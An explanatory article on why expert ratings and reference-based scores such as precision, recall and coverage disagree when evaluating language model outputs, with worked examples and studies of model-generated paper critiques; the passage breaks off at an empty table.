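# Why expert ratings and reference-based scores of language model outputs disagree

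## What expert ratings and reference-based scores each measure

Researchers who evaluate a language model, a program that writes text in response to a prompt, need to score its output. This is easy when a question has one short answer, but many questions call for a list or an explanation, such as the treatments for an infection, the findings of a report, or the weaknesses of a study. Evaluators mostly score such answers either by asking experts to rate them on a scale or by comparing them with a list of correct answers prepared beforehand and counting the matches. The same answer can get high ratings and match very little of the list.

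For example, a researcher might ask a model to list the weaknesses of a scientific paper. Experts in the field might judge the list accurate and thorough. But comparing it with a list drawn from the paper's actual peer reviews could show that most of the model's points don't appear in the reviews, and that the model missed most of the points the peer reviewers made.

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports both expert ratings and a reference-based score for model-written criticisms of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Experts rated MARG highest. In this system, several copies of a model share the work of reading and criticising a paper, and a stronger version can also look up related papers. Experts gave its points about 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 for faithfulness to the paper, soundness and importance,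 but did not grade how thorough the list was as a whole. Its points had a 17.7% overlap with the weaknesses that the conference's reviewers had raised, roughly the overlap between two ten-item lists that share three items.

Expert ratings can be higher than reference-based scores because the reference list is missing valid answers, because raters accept or score highly answers that a stricter standard would mark down, or because the answers are more specific or more general than the entries on the list.

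### How experts rate an output

An expert rating is a score that a knowledgeable reviewer gives an output on a scale, here for accuracy or comprehensiveness (which some studies call completeness). The evaluators choose the raters, decide what to show them, and define each point on the scale. They then average the scores or have the raters resolve their disagreements.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health care studies that used human raters. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and 47 studies had five or fewer raters. Five-point scales were the most common format. Accuracy usually meant factual correctness, but in 12 studies it partly or entirely meant agreement with clinical guidelines or the medical literature. Five studies did not define their criteria.

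What raters see also varies widely. Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*, had physicians write questions in their own specialties and grade ChatGPT's answers from their own expertise. The two heart specialists in *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* used clinical guidelines as well as experience. Two doctors in *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology* graded against a textbook author's answers and took their disagreements to a third assessor, which is a simple form of adjudication (a second, closer judgement of disputed items). Xu and colleagues' raters scored each point without a reference, then saw the peer reviewers' list and could revise their scores. A rating can therefore involve a reference, but it is still a rating as long as a person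 weighs the output and picks a point on a scale rather than counting matches.

The wording of a scale's points matters more than their number. The table paraphrases two pairs of scales, one from Goodman's study and the other from *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models in Improving the Readability* (Sriram, Jain and colleagues, 2026). In the second study, chatbots rewrote web pages about peripheral nerve surgery in simpler language. Two neurosurgery residents compared a sample of the rewrites with the original pages, without knowing which chatbot had written each rewrite.

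| Score | Accuracy and quality, Sriram and colleagues | Accuracy, Goodman and colleagues | Comprehensiveness, Sriram and colleagues | Completeness, Goodman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very poor, or mostly inaccurate | Completely incorrect | Less than the source | Significant parts missing |
| 2 | Poor, or substantially inaccurate | More incorrect than correct | Equal to the source | All aspects covered, at the minimum |
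| 3 | Moderate, some inaccuracy | About half and half | More than the source | All aspects covered, with extras |
| 4 | High, minimal inaccuracy | More correct than incorrect | | |
| 5 | Complete accuracy | Nearly all correct | | |
| 6 | | Completely correct | | |

ChatGPT's rewrites had a median comprehensiveness of 2 out of 3 in the nerve surgery study. A 2 there means that the rewrite covered as much as the original page, so the score can't be read as 67%. On Goodman's scale, a 2 means minimally adequate. *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of headache cases, defines 4 out of 5 for diagnostic accuracy as more than 75% accurate. Its comprehensiveness scale runs from "completely non-comprehensive" to "completely comprehensive", but the points in between are labeled with percentages correct or incorrect, so some raters may have graded accuracy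 twice.

Short scales can also produce a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top and no longer separate good outputs from better ones. In the main part of Goodman's study, the physicians gave 96 of 180 answers the top mark for completeness. They also gave no completeness score to answers they had marked completely incorrect, so the completeness figures exclude the worst answers.

In one of those answers, ChatGPT responded to an infectious disease specialist who asked which oral antibiotics may treat MRSA, a staphylococcus infection that resists many drugs. ChatGPT named doxycycline, clindamycin, tetracycline, minocycline, linezolid, daptomycin and telavancin. The specialist gave the answer 3 out of 6 for accuracy, because some of the drugs have no oral form, and 1 out of 3 for completeness, because it left out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one of the most important options.

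### How evaluators score an output against a reference set

A reference set is the list of answers, facts or findings that an evaluation treats as correct. Xu and colleagues built theirs from the "weaknesses" sections of the conference's peer reviews. They split each section into separate items and had OpenAI's GPT-4o discard any item that had fewer than 20 words or lacked a substantive suggestion. They then kept only the items about methodology, experimental design, analysis of results or coverage of the literature. The reference set in *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which describes another system for finding weaknesses in papers, also includes criticisms from later papers that cited the work. It excludes weaknesses that the original authors had already admitted, and has 1,905 entries for 414 papers.

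These choices determine what can count as correct. Xu's list excludes a reviewer's fifteen-word complaint, even if it is fair. Some evaluators write a rubric for each question, listing points that a good answer should contain or avoid.

The score also depends on the matching rule, which determines whether a model's answer counts as a match for a reference entry. The simplest rule requires identical wording. It is quick to apply and gives consistent results, but it misses synonyms. A model that answered "co-trimoxazole" would get no credit if the reference entry were "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole", though they are the same drug. A person can compare meanings but takes longer, and a language model can do the comparison instead. The judging model in *Tree-of-Concerns* receives two weaknesses and decides whether they point to the same underlying concern, even in different words. Its instructions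 end "Be conservative: if unsure, answer False", so doubtful pairs count as misses. A more generous instruction would presumably raise every system's score without any change in the outputs.

With the matches in hand the rest is arithmetic. Let n be the number of answers the model gave, r the number of entries in the reference set, and m the number of matched pairs, where each answer and each entry may belong to only one pair. Then:

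- precision = m / n, the share of the model's answers that match an entry
- recall = m / r, the share of the entries that the model's answers match (some papers call it coverage)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2m / (n + r)

F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference set for the MRSA question has five entries: clindamycin, doxycycline, minocycline, linezolid and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. ChatGPT's seven drugs include four of them, so precision is 4/7 (57%), recall is 4/5 (80%) and F1 is 8/12 (67%). The overlap figure that Xu and colleagues report is the Jaccard index, a measure related to F1. It divides the number of matches by the number of distinct items on the two lists, m / (n + r − m), which here is 4/8 (50%).

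The three remaining drugs don't match any answer on the list, so they all count equally as false positives when precision is calculated. This is right for daptomycin and telavancin, which doctors give by injection or infusion. But tetracycline does have an oral form and is missing from the list.

The one-to-one condition prevents two nearly identical answers from both matching the same reference entry and raising precision. *Tree-of-Concerns* applies the condition to precision by going down the model's list in order and letting each reference entry match only once. Its recall figure, Coverage@10, counts the reference entries matched by at least one of the model's first ten answers. Both figures are averages over papers, so a paper with two reference entries weighs as much as a paper with fourteen.

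### Which question each score answers

A rater who grades accuracy judges whether the output is true, while precision measures how much of the output is on the reference list. The two would agree if the list contained every true answer and no false ones, all at the same level of detail as the output. Tetracycline is an example of how a small departure from these conditions can make them disagree.

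For comprehensiveness, the rater judges whether anything seems to be missing, while recall measures how much of the list the model found. Noticing an omission is hard because the rater has to think of the missing item, relying on memory unless the evaluators supply a source text or an answer key. However, a rater can weigh a missing item by its importance, whereas recall counts every entry the same, so a rating is sometimes less favorable than recall. The specialist gave the MRSA answer the lowest possible mark for completeness, apparently because of a single serious omission, but its recall against the illustrative list is 80%.

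Recall also requires a list of the correct items, which accuracy does not. *Automated identification of contextually relevant biomedical entities with grounded LLMs* describes a study in which nephrology researchers judged, in interviews, the terms that models had picked out to describe six of their own papers. Their judgments showed what share of the suggested terms was right, but recall and F1 could not be computed because the number of valid terms had no clear upper bound. A rater can score comprehensiveness without knowing that number, so the rating can be used almost anywhere, but an output rated 3 out of 3 may still have any number of omissions the rater did not think of.

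The two methods may evaluate different things. Xu and colleagues' raters graded each weakness separately, whereas the overlap score describes a whole list of weaknesses. If a system adds ten more sound points that are not in the reference, its average rating stays the same but its precision falls.

### Disagreement over level and disagreement over order

Expert ratings and reference-based scores can disagree over the level of quality or over the order of the systems. In a disagreement over level, both methods rank the systems the same way, but one gives high marks and the other low ones. In a disagreement over order, the two methods differ on which system is better.

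In *Tree-of-Concerns*, a panel's ratings and the reference-based scores agree on which of four systems is best but give very different impressions of whether it is good enough to use. The panel, made up of two human researchers and two language models, rated how valid each system's claims were, on a scale where 3 means partially valid and 5 strongly valid. The full system averaged 4.3, and the three rival methods averaged 3.5, 3.2 and 2.7. Precision put the four in the same order, at 40.3%, 22.5%, 14.4% and 11.7%, and so did Coverage@10. The full system's average rating is not far short of strongly valid, yet about three in five of its claims count as false positives under the precision score. A five-point scale and a percentage have no common unit, so comparing them depends on how the points on the scale are worded.

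Xu and colleagues found that, without the literature search, MARG came first of five systems on all three expert ratings but fourth on overlap, at 15.2% against 16.3% for the leader, Llama-3.3-70B. Only about two percentage points separate first from last on overlap, so this ranking deserves less trust than the one from the ratings. Xu and colleagues attribute MARG's lower overlap to its making more comments than the other systems. The arithmetic supports this, because a longer list can match more reference entries and still have a lower overlap. A list of ten points with three matches against ten reference entries has an overlap of 3/17, or 18%. A list of twenty with four matches against the same entries has an overlap of 4/26, or 15%.

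In physics marking too, scores can match the reference marks on average and still rank the essays wrongly. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of five essays with reference marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives those same five marks in reverse order matches the average and the spread exactly, but has a rank correlation of −1, the worst possible. A marker who takes five marks off every essay has about the same average error, 5 marks against 4.8, but ranks the essays perfectly. In the paper's experiments, showing language models sample essays with their marks moved the models' average close to the human average, but the models' ranking of the essays they had to mark still had almost no relation to the human ranking.

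Differences in score level are easier to correct than differences in ranking, because subtracting a constant or multiplying by a factor can bring scores onto the same scale but can't fix a wrong order. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the language models gave higher average scores than human reviewers in every funding call, and their scores were less spread out. The paper still treats the scores as useful for ranking, since they can be adjusted in this way to match the human scale.

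### Neither score is the truth by definition

When expert ratings and reference-based scores disagree, neither should be assumed correct. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that when two evaluations reach different conclusions, nobody can call one right and the other wrong without first testing the validity of each, meaning how closely it tracks what people care about. In their experience at Microsoft, close inspection of discrepancies sometimes shows that the "gold" label was wrong.

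A reference set usually also consists of expert judgements, made earlier by other people. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* compares a model's verdicts with those in Cochrane reviews, which are respected summaries of medical evidence. The paper presents the result as alignment with experts and does not assume that the experts were correct, partly because human assessors using the same checklist often disagree with one another. Raters are no more reliable as a standard. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges who saw two near-identical documents for the same search agreed with their own earlier verdict only 76 to 85% of the time.

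Agreement between expert ratings and reference-based scores would not establish what each one measures, either. Two measures can rise and fall together because both depend on a third factor. For instance, a relevance score for search results might agree with users' clicks only because both depend on keywords in a page's title.

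## How missing references, lenient raters and level of detail produce a gap

An invented example shows how each cause works. Suppose that a question has 100 valid answers and that the reference set holds 50 of them. A model gives 50 answers, of which 40 are valid and 10 are wrong. The reference set contains 20 of the 40 valid ones. The model phrases 4 of those 20 at a different level of detail from the reference, and the matching rule misses them, which leaves 16 matches. Raters then accept or reject each of the 50 answers. They accept all 40 valid answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. (Most real raters use a scale, but a yes or no puts their verdicts in the same unit as precision.)

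These counts give five results:

- measured precision = 16/50 = 32%
- measured recall = 16/50 = 32%, since the reference also has 50 entries
- true precision = 40/50 = 80%
- true recall = 40/100 = 40%
- rater acceptance = 44/50 = 88%

Rater acceptance (88%) is 56 points above measured precision (32%), and true precision lies between them. Leniency accounts for 8 points, because removing the 4 wrong answers that the raters accepted lowers 88% to 80%. Missing references account for 40 points, because removing the 20 valid answers that the reference lacks lowers 80% to 40%. The last 8 points, from 40% to 32%, come from the 4 answers at a different level of detail from the reference. *Tree-of-Concerns* has an example in which a model's output includes one particular missing ablation (an experiment that removes part of a system to see what the part contributes), while the reference entry is the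 broader "insufficient ablation study".

The split between the two causes depends partly on which one is fixed first. If the evaluators added the 50 missing entries but kept a matching rule that misses one valid answer in five, they would find 32 matches and precision would be 64%. Completing the reference alone adds 32 points, fixing the rule alone adds 8, and doing both adds 48. The extra 8 points require both fixes, because 4 of the 20 answers outside the reference would also fail the matching rule.

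Ratings for comprehensiveness can also be too high because raters don't know all the answers that the model missed. If a model lists 40 of 100 correct answers, a rater who can think of only 10 of the 60 missing ones will judge the list to be 80% complete (40 of 50), although true recall is 40%.

### The general formulas

Five shares describe the example:

- t, the valid share of the model's output (40/50 = 0.8)
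- c, the share of those valid answers that are present in the reference (20/40 = 0.5)
- d, the share of those present that the matching rule recognises (16/20 = 0.8)
- s, the rate at which raters accept valid answers (40/40 = 1)
- f, the rate at which raters accept invalid answers (4/10 = 0.4)

The two scores are then:

- measured precision = t × c × d = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32%
- rater acceptance = t × s + (1 − t) × f = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88%

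*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the acceptance formula to language models that judge other models' outputs. Medical researchers use the same kind of formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Given s and f, an evaluator can solve the formula for t, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does, but estimating s and f requires a set of outputs already known to be valid or invalid.

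Only t appears in both formulas, so the two scores can respond differently to a better model. Acceptance rises with t at the rate s − f, so lenient raters can produce a ceiling effect. If they accept every valid answer and 90% of the invalid ones, raising a model's valid share from 50% to 90% raises acceptance only from 95% to 99%.

Expert ratings and reference-based scores can also rank two models in opposite orders. With the raters and matching rule from the example, a second model with a valid share of 70%, of which 70% is in the reference, has an acceptance of 82% and a measured precision of 39%. The first model has a higher acceptance, 88%, but a lower measured precision, 32%. The second model makes more mistakes, but a larger share of its valid output is in the reference.

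An evaluator who treats every unmatched answer as wrong assumes that c and d both equal 1. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, labels unmatched items "hallucinated". *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well a model could reconstruct the bibliographic records of 50 publications. It takes a more careful approach, reporting precision and recall but no hallucination rate, because there was no second source for checking the unmatched values.

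Peer review suggests how low c × d can be. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review some papers independently. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the reviews of 298 of these papers into separate points and compare them. One committee raised 34.3% of the other's points at some level of detail, but only 11.9% exactly. Human reviewers scored against another committee therefore have a measured precision of 34%, or 12% if only exact matches count. A model with a similar score may be no worse than the reviewers.

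Only about a third of the matches under the loose rule also count under the strict one, but a looser rule lets in matches by chance. Liu and colleagues took the review points that could be checked against the papers, sorted them into categories, and counted two points as agreeing if they fell into the same one. With 6,000 narrow categories, 2.0% of a reviewer's points agreed with another review of the same paper, and 0.1% with a review of a different paper. With 50 broad categories, the figures were 22.1% and 12.4%, so more than half of the agreement would occur even between reviews of different papers. The formula for precision does not account for these chance matches, which raise the measured precision.

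Reference-based scoring also treats every reference entry as valid. Liu and colleagues had a language model search 101 of the papers for passages that contradicted the reviewers' points, and it found that the papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete points. They used the final versions of the papers, so some of these criticisms may have been fair when the reviewers made them. When a reference contains a mistaken criticism, a model gets higher recall by repeating it than by leaving it out.

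### Why missing entries lower precision but may leave recall alone

For a model that gives n answers and a reference with r entries:

measured recall = n × t × c × d / r

Let V be the number of all valid answers, here 100. Suppose that the reference is an independent sample of them, so that the model's valid answers are neither more nor less likely than other valid answers to be in it. Then c equals r/V on average, r cancels, and what remains is:

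measured recall = (n × t / V) × d = true recall × d

In the example, this is 40% × 0.8 = 32%. All of the shortfall comes from the matching rule. If the reference had only 25 entries, it would contain 10 of the model's valid answers, and 8 of them would be matched. Measured precision would halve to 16%, while recall would stay at 32% (8/25).

Statisticians know this result from "positive and unlabelled" data, in which some valid items are labelled and nobody has checked the rest. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that evaluators can estimate recall directly if the labelled items are a random subset of the valid ones. Precision also requires an estimate of how many valid items are unlabelled. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) states the condition that the labelled items must be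 representative of all the valid ones.

Even when entries are missing at random, a small reference gives noisy results. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, took three test collections for search engines and randomly removed 90% of the judgements that marked a passage as relevant. They then ranked the search systems again, counting unjudged passages as irrelevant, as is common practice. The rank correlation with the original order was between 0.51 and 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. They measured nDCG@10, which gives more weight to relevant passages near the top of the results, rather than recall, but any score that relies on the few remaining entries has the same weakness.

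The bigger problem is that references are seldom random samples. People who write a reference tend to list what is easy to notice, and models probably do too. Suppose that half of the 100 valid answers are obvious and half obscure, and that the reference lists exactly the 50 obvious ones. Of the model's 40 valid answers, 30 are obvious and 10 obscure. The matching rule catches 24 of the 30 that are in the reference, so measured recall rises to 48%, although the model still gave only 40% of the valid answers. A perfect matching rule would give 60%, and one that missed a third of the matches would give 40%, which equals the true recall only by coincidence.

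Measured recall would instead be too low if a reference left out the points that models find most easily, for instance because those points seemed too trivial to write down.

The same assumption underlies a method for estimating how many items two searchers both missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) describes its simplest form, which estimates the total by multiplying the two searchers' counts and dividing by the number of items both found. If the model and the reference authors are the two searchers, the original example gives 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 valid answers, which is correct. When the overlap is 30 because both favour obvious answers, the estimate falls to 67. The method then underestimates the number of valid answers and overestimates the model's share of them.

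The two NeurIPS committees seem to have raised more of the same issues than independent committees would. Liu and colleagues estimated how many issues further reviewers from the same pool would raise, using a method from ecology that infers the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. One committee had raised about 18% of the estimated total, so if the committees were independent, about 18% of the other committee's issues should also appear in its reviews. On average, each committee raised 57.3% of the issues in their combined list, which implies that they shared about 15% of that list, or a quarter of each committee's own issues. The estimated total is uncertain, but a higher overlap is what we would expect if both committees tended to notice the obvious issues.

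Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated how missing data affects the scores of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They generated the full set of items that each simulated user would like, revealed only some of them to the evaluation, and compared the scores with those from the full set. Recall was unbiased when they revealed items uniformly at random, but too high when they were more likely to reveal popular items. Precision was generally too low, and the error was larger for a perfect recommender than for one that just suggested popular items.

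*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) provides a small real-world example. A language model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments, and two annotators shared the checking, with some judgments going to both. Recall was 75.5% against a reference containing every issue that either annotator had identified. For judgments that both had read, the study also tried keeping only the issues both had found, and recall rose to 84.1% even though the model's output was the same. Precision stayed at 94.9% because the annotators agreed on which of the model's issues were really in the judgments.

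### Whether coverage alone is enough

Some researchers respond to incomplete references by not using precision. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) built a system that lists the limitations of scientific papers. They argue that any reference list of limitations will be incomplete, so an unmatched limitation may still be valid, and precision would unfairly penalise the model for it. Their main score is coverage, which is recall averaged over papers.

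They are right that precision is a poor measure of level. In the invented example, it is 32% when 80% of the answers are valid. Their argument that coverage is more robust is less convincing, because coverage needs a reference that is independent of the system. Their reference combines limitations that the papers' authors stated with criticisms from the papers' public reviews. The system uses several copies of a language model in different roles. One collects limitations that the authors state elsewhere in the paper, and another imitates a peer reviewer. This design is sensible, but it directs the system towards the kinds of limitations that the reference contains, so its coverage probably overstates its recall of all valid limitations.

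Vague wording can also raise coverage. Under their formula, one generated limitation can match several reference entries, so a vague complaint that the experiments are too narrow might cover a missing dataset, a missing comparison and a missing task if the judging model accepts loose matches.

Coverage also doesn't fall when a model adds wrong answers. If the model in the invented example added 150 of them, measured recall would stay at 32% while true precision dropped from 80% to 20%. Raters who still accepted 40% of wrong answers would accept 52% of the list, down from 88%, so their ratings would reflect a decline that coverage doesn't. Saunders and Freitas warn against using precision or recall alone, because it is fairly easy to maximise one by sacrificing the other. Combining them in F1 does not solve the problem when the reference is sparse. *From Lazy to Prolific* (2024), a study of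 models that suggest key phrases, notes that F1 can then misleadingly favour "lazy" models, which list few items.

Al Azher and colleagues' results show what a precision-type score adds. They tried having a judging model criticise the limitations their system generated, then having the system rewrite them. With Llama 3 8B, a small model, coverage fell from 66.5% to 53.8%, while the share of generated limitations that matched the reference rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. The feedback failed if judged on coverage alone, but with both scores it looks more like a trade-off, and Al Azher and colleagues describe the new lists as more polished but less varied. Neither precision figure is correct in absolute terms, but comparing them is reasonably fair because both versions were scored against the same reference. If c and d stayed the same, the valid share rose by about a fifth. It may have risen by less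 if the feedback also pushed the system toward the kind of point that reviewers usually make.

Tian and Ekstrand's simulation shows that the worse system can score higher on recall. In the version that best reproduced purchases on Steam, a video game shop, the perfect recommender had higher recall than the one that suggested popular games in only 5% of runs, but higher precision in all of them. Precision isn't reliably better, though, since in one version based on film ratings the worse recommender scored higher on both measures in every run.

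*Decoupled Gradient Harmonized Detector for Partial Annotation* (2020) studies cell detection on microscope images that annotators had only partly labelled. It treats precision as unreliable and relies mainly on recall, but it still requires precision above 20% and counts false detections in normal regions of tissue, where any detection is an error even if labels are missing elsewhere. A comparable check for a list of a paper's weaknesses might be to count the claims that the paper's own text contradicts.

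### Telling the causes apart

Changing one thing at a time in the invented example shows which scores each cause affects.

| Change to the example | Rater acceptance | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 32% | 32% |
| Reference holds all 100 valid answers | 88% | 64% | 32% |
| Matching rule recognises every true match | 88% | 40% | 40% |
| Raters reject every wrong answer | 80% | 32% | 32% |
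| Only 20 of the model's 50 answers are valid | 64% | 16% | 16% |
| Reference holds only the 50 obvious answers | 88% | 48% | 48% |

If precision rises and recall does not change when evaluators extend the reference, missing entries contributed to the gap. If both rise when evaluators let the matching rule ignore differences in detail, level of detail contributed, provided that the new matches are not due to chance. If raters accept fewer answers under stricter instructions, this suggests they were lenient before, as long as they have not started rejecting valid answers too. A reference full of obvious answers is harder to spot because it raises both precision and recall, much as a better matching rule does. Extending the reference reveals the problem, since going from the 50 obvious answers to all 100 would raise precision from 48% to 64% but lower recall from 48% to 32%.

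Without such changes, the headline scores are compatible with very different explanations. Here are three other ways to get 88% acceptance, 32% precision and 32% recall from 50 answers and 50 reference entries:

- The reference is complete, the matching rule is perfect and only 16 of the model's answers are valid. The raters accept those 16 and 28 of the 34 wrong ones, so the whole gap is leniency.
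- The raters make no mistakes, so 44 answers are valid. The matching rule is perfect, but the reference lacks 28 of the 44, and the whole gap comes from missing entries.
- The raters again make no mistakes and 44 answers are valid. The reference contains all of them, but the model phrased 28 at another level of detail and the matching rule missed those.

At least 16 answers are valid if every match is genuine, and at most 44 are valid if the raters never reject a valid answer. Under these assumptions, the valid share is between 32% and 88%, and the scores can't narrow that range. Bekker and Davis describe the same difficulty for unlabelled data in general, where few labels may mean that few items are valid, or that many are valid but few have a label.

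An expert could narrow down the cause of the gap by checking the 34 unmatched answers against the evidence. In the original example, the expert would find 24 valid answers and 10 wrong ones. If leniency explained the whole gap, all 34 would be wrong. If missing references or level of detail explained it, 28 would be valid. To distinguish between those two causes, the expert would have to check whether the reference already contained the same points in broader or narrower terms.

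## Studies that scored the same outputs both ways

*Tree-of-Concerns* compares the two kinds of score most completely, because it also checks the answers that did not match the reference. Its system looks for weaknesses that a scientific paper's authors did not mention. Five copies of a language model, called skeptics, each look for one kind of weakness: scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility or fairness. A skeptic supports each claim with a quotation from the paper. Another copy replies on the authors' behalf, and the skeptic then revises or drops the claim. A moderator, also a copy of the model, keeps or rejects the claim and can request up to two narrower follow-up claims. A final review corrects the category and severity of the remaining claims.

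In a test on 100 papers, the system had a precision of 40.3% and a validity rating of 4.3 out of 5. Its first ten claims per paper covered 36.1% of the reference entries, and the panel rated the claims 4.0 on average for specificity.

"Expert" overstates this panel's qualifications. Its members were a doctoral student in computer science, an undergraduate in electrical engineering, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the claims, so one of the raters was a newer version of the model it was rating. The two students did not know which system had written which claim, and their validity scores correlated closely with the models' (0.86), so leaving out the models would probably not change the results much. The panel did not rate comprehensiveness, so there is no rating to compare with the 36.1%.

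The panel rated the three rival methods and three cut-down versions of the system. The first rival is a single prompt for a list of weaknesses. The second is a single skeptic that reasons through all five categories without a debate. The third, DIAGPaper, works through 20 fixed review questions.

| System | Validity (1–5) | Specific (1–5) | Precision | Coverage@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.3 | 4.0 | 40.3% | 36.1% |
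| Without the final review | 3.9 | 3.7 | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| Without branches (one general skeptic) | 3.7 | 3.1 | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Without follow-up claims or final review | 3.6 | 2.8 | 21.4% | 14.9% |
| Single skeptic, no debate | 3.5 | 3.4 | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| Single prompt | 3.2 | 2.6 | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| DIAGPaper | 2.7 | 2.5 | 11.7% | 14.5% |

Precision puts the seven systems in almost the same order as validity. The only inversion is between the version without follow-up claims and the single skeptic, which are close on both measures. Coverage follows validity much less well. Its rank correlation with validity is 0.54, compared with 0.96 for precision. (Seven systems is a small number, and four of them are versions of the same one.)

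The version without branches, which has the third-highest validity but the lowest coverage, shows why. It runs one debate instead of five, so it can make at most three claims about a paper, while the test papers average almost six reference entries. Even if all its claims matched, it would find only about half of the entries. Validity and precision are averages over claims, so making few claims doesn't lower them.

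Ratings can also help explain a low reference-based score. The panel gave DIAGPaper 2.7 for validity, below "partially valid", so its low precision is less likely to be due to good points that the reference lacked. However, the comparison is a little unfair to DIAGPaper because some of its questions are about grammar, novelty and missing citations, which the reference leaves out on purpose.

### What the unmatched claims were

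About 60% of the full system's claims matched nothing in the reference. The researchers who built the system took a random sample of 100 of these and sorted them by hand:

- 40 described a real weakness in more detail than the reference did.
- 27 described a real weakness that no reviewer or later paper had recorded.
- 20 repeated a weakness that the paper's authors had already admitted.
- 13 were wrong. Some cited made-up statistics, for instance, or complained that a comparison was missing when it was in the supplementary tables.

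If the sample is representative, about 40 of every 100 claims the system makes match the reference, 24 are real but too detailed, 16 are real but unrecorded, 12 are already admitted and 8 are wrong. About 80% would then be real weaknesses that the authors had not mentioned, twice the measured precision. In the formula t × c × d, t (the share of claims that are valid) is about 0.80, c (the share of valid claims present in the reference) is also about 0.80, and d (the share of those that the matching rule counts as matches) is about 0.63.

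So differences in level of detail lowered precision more than missing reference entries did, unlike in the invented example. But a looser matching rule wouldn't recover all 24 points, because each reference entry can match only one claim. If a system names three specific missing ablations and the reference has one entry about insufficient ablations, at least two of the three claims will count as false positives.

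The 80% is probably an overestimate. The researchers judged their own system, which they acknowledge could bias the results, especially for the 27 unrecorded weaknesses. If a stricter judge rejected half of those, the valid share would fall to 72%. The calculation also assumes that every matched claim is sound, although reviewers make mistakes. And with only 100 claims in the sample, the share of unmatched claims that are wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Still, the true figure would be as low as 40% only if all 67 claims the researchers accepted were invalid.

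The 20 claims that repeated an admitted weakness are true, so a rater who judges only validity should accept them. Precision counts them as errors, which is correct here because the task was to find weaknesses that the authors had not mentioned. The panel scored "novelty" separately and gave the full system 4.2 out of 5.

Another test shows how much precision depends on the level of detail. The system normally stops after one round of follow-up claims. When the researchers allowed a second round, precision fell from 40.3% to 22.1%, while coverage rose by only 1.3 points, to 37.4%. They attribute this to the second round splitting already specific concerns into narrow or overlapping ones. Precision would fall by about this much if the list grew by 80% and none of the new claims matched.

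The first round of follow-up claims had the opposite effect. Without the final review, the first round raised precision from 21.4% to 34.6% and the panel's specificity score from 2.8 to 3.7. The reference entries seem to have a typical level of detail, and claims match best when they are close to it. The test of the second round has no panel ratings, so it is unclear whether the extra claims were worse or just narrower.

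The reference also contains far more of some kinds of weakness than others. Fairness accounts for 0.9% of the reference entries for the test papers but 18.5% of the system's claims, and reproducibility for 7.0% and 18.5%. *Tree-of-Concerns* attributes the difference mostly to reviewers overlooking these problems. That may be right, but a skeptic whose only job is to find fairness problems will also tend to find them in papers where they hardly matter. 22% of the fairness claims matched a reference entry, compared with 43% of the theoretical ones. The panel's averages combine all five categories, so they don't show whether the fairness claims were as good as the rest.

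Coverage is also limited because some reference entries can't be found from the paper alone. The researchers examined 50 entries that none of the systems had found and judged that 42% required outside knowledge. For example, one entry states that a 2020 audio synthesis method can't fully reproduce commercial sound effects, a point taken from a 2025 paper. The version without the final review found 45.1% of the weaknesses raised by peer reviewers but only 31.8% of those raised in later papers. A rater who reads the 2020 paper is unlikely to mark a list down for missing something that nobody knew at the time.

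### When people are stricter than the reference-based score

In some studies the gap is reversed. Xu and colleagues also built a test with known answers by planting flaws in good papers. For instance, GPT-4o removed all the comparisons with existing methods from a paper, or swapped a suitable technique for an unsuitable one. Human experts then checked the result. A system passed if one of its top three criticisms identified the type of flaw. Because it had only one flaw to find, an incomplete reference could not lower its score.

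GPT-4o marked the answers on the full set of 1,000 examples, and human experts marked a random sample of 100. The humans gave all five systems lower scores than GPT-4o did. MARG's pass rate was 68.1% with GPT-4o marking and 54.8% with the humans, and the gaps for the other systems ranged from 6 to 16 points. The choice of sample could explain part of this, but GPT-4o probably accepted more answers that were almost right.

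*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) is a more extreme case, from computer security. It compared language models with human analysts, using risk analyses from an Italian security company. Each test item describes a situation, such as a log-in application that programmers built in-house and did not test before release. The reference lists the threats and vulnerabilities that the company identified. Three senior security specialists judged whether each analysis was comprehensive (captured the risk and its vulnerabilities) and whether a reader could act on it.

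| Who wrote the analysis | Precision | Recall | Judged comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
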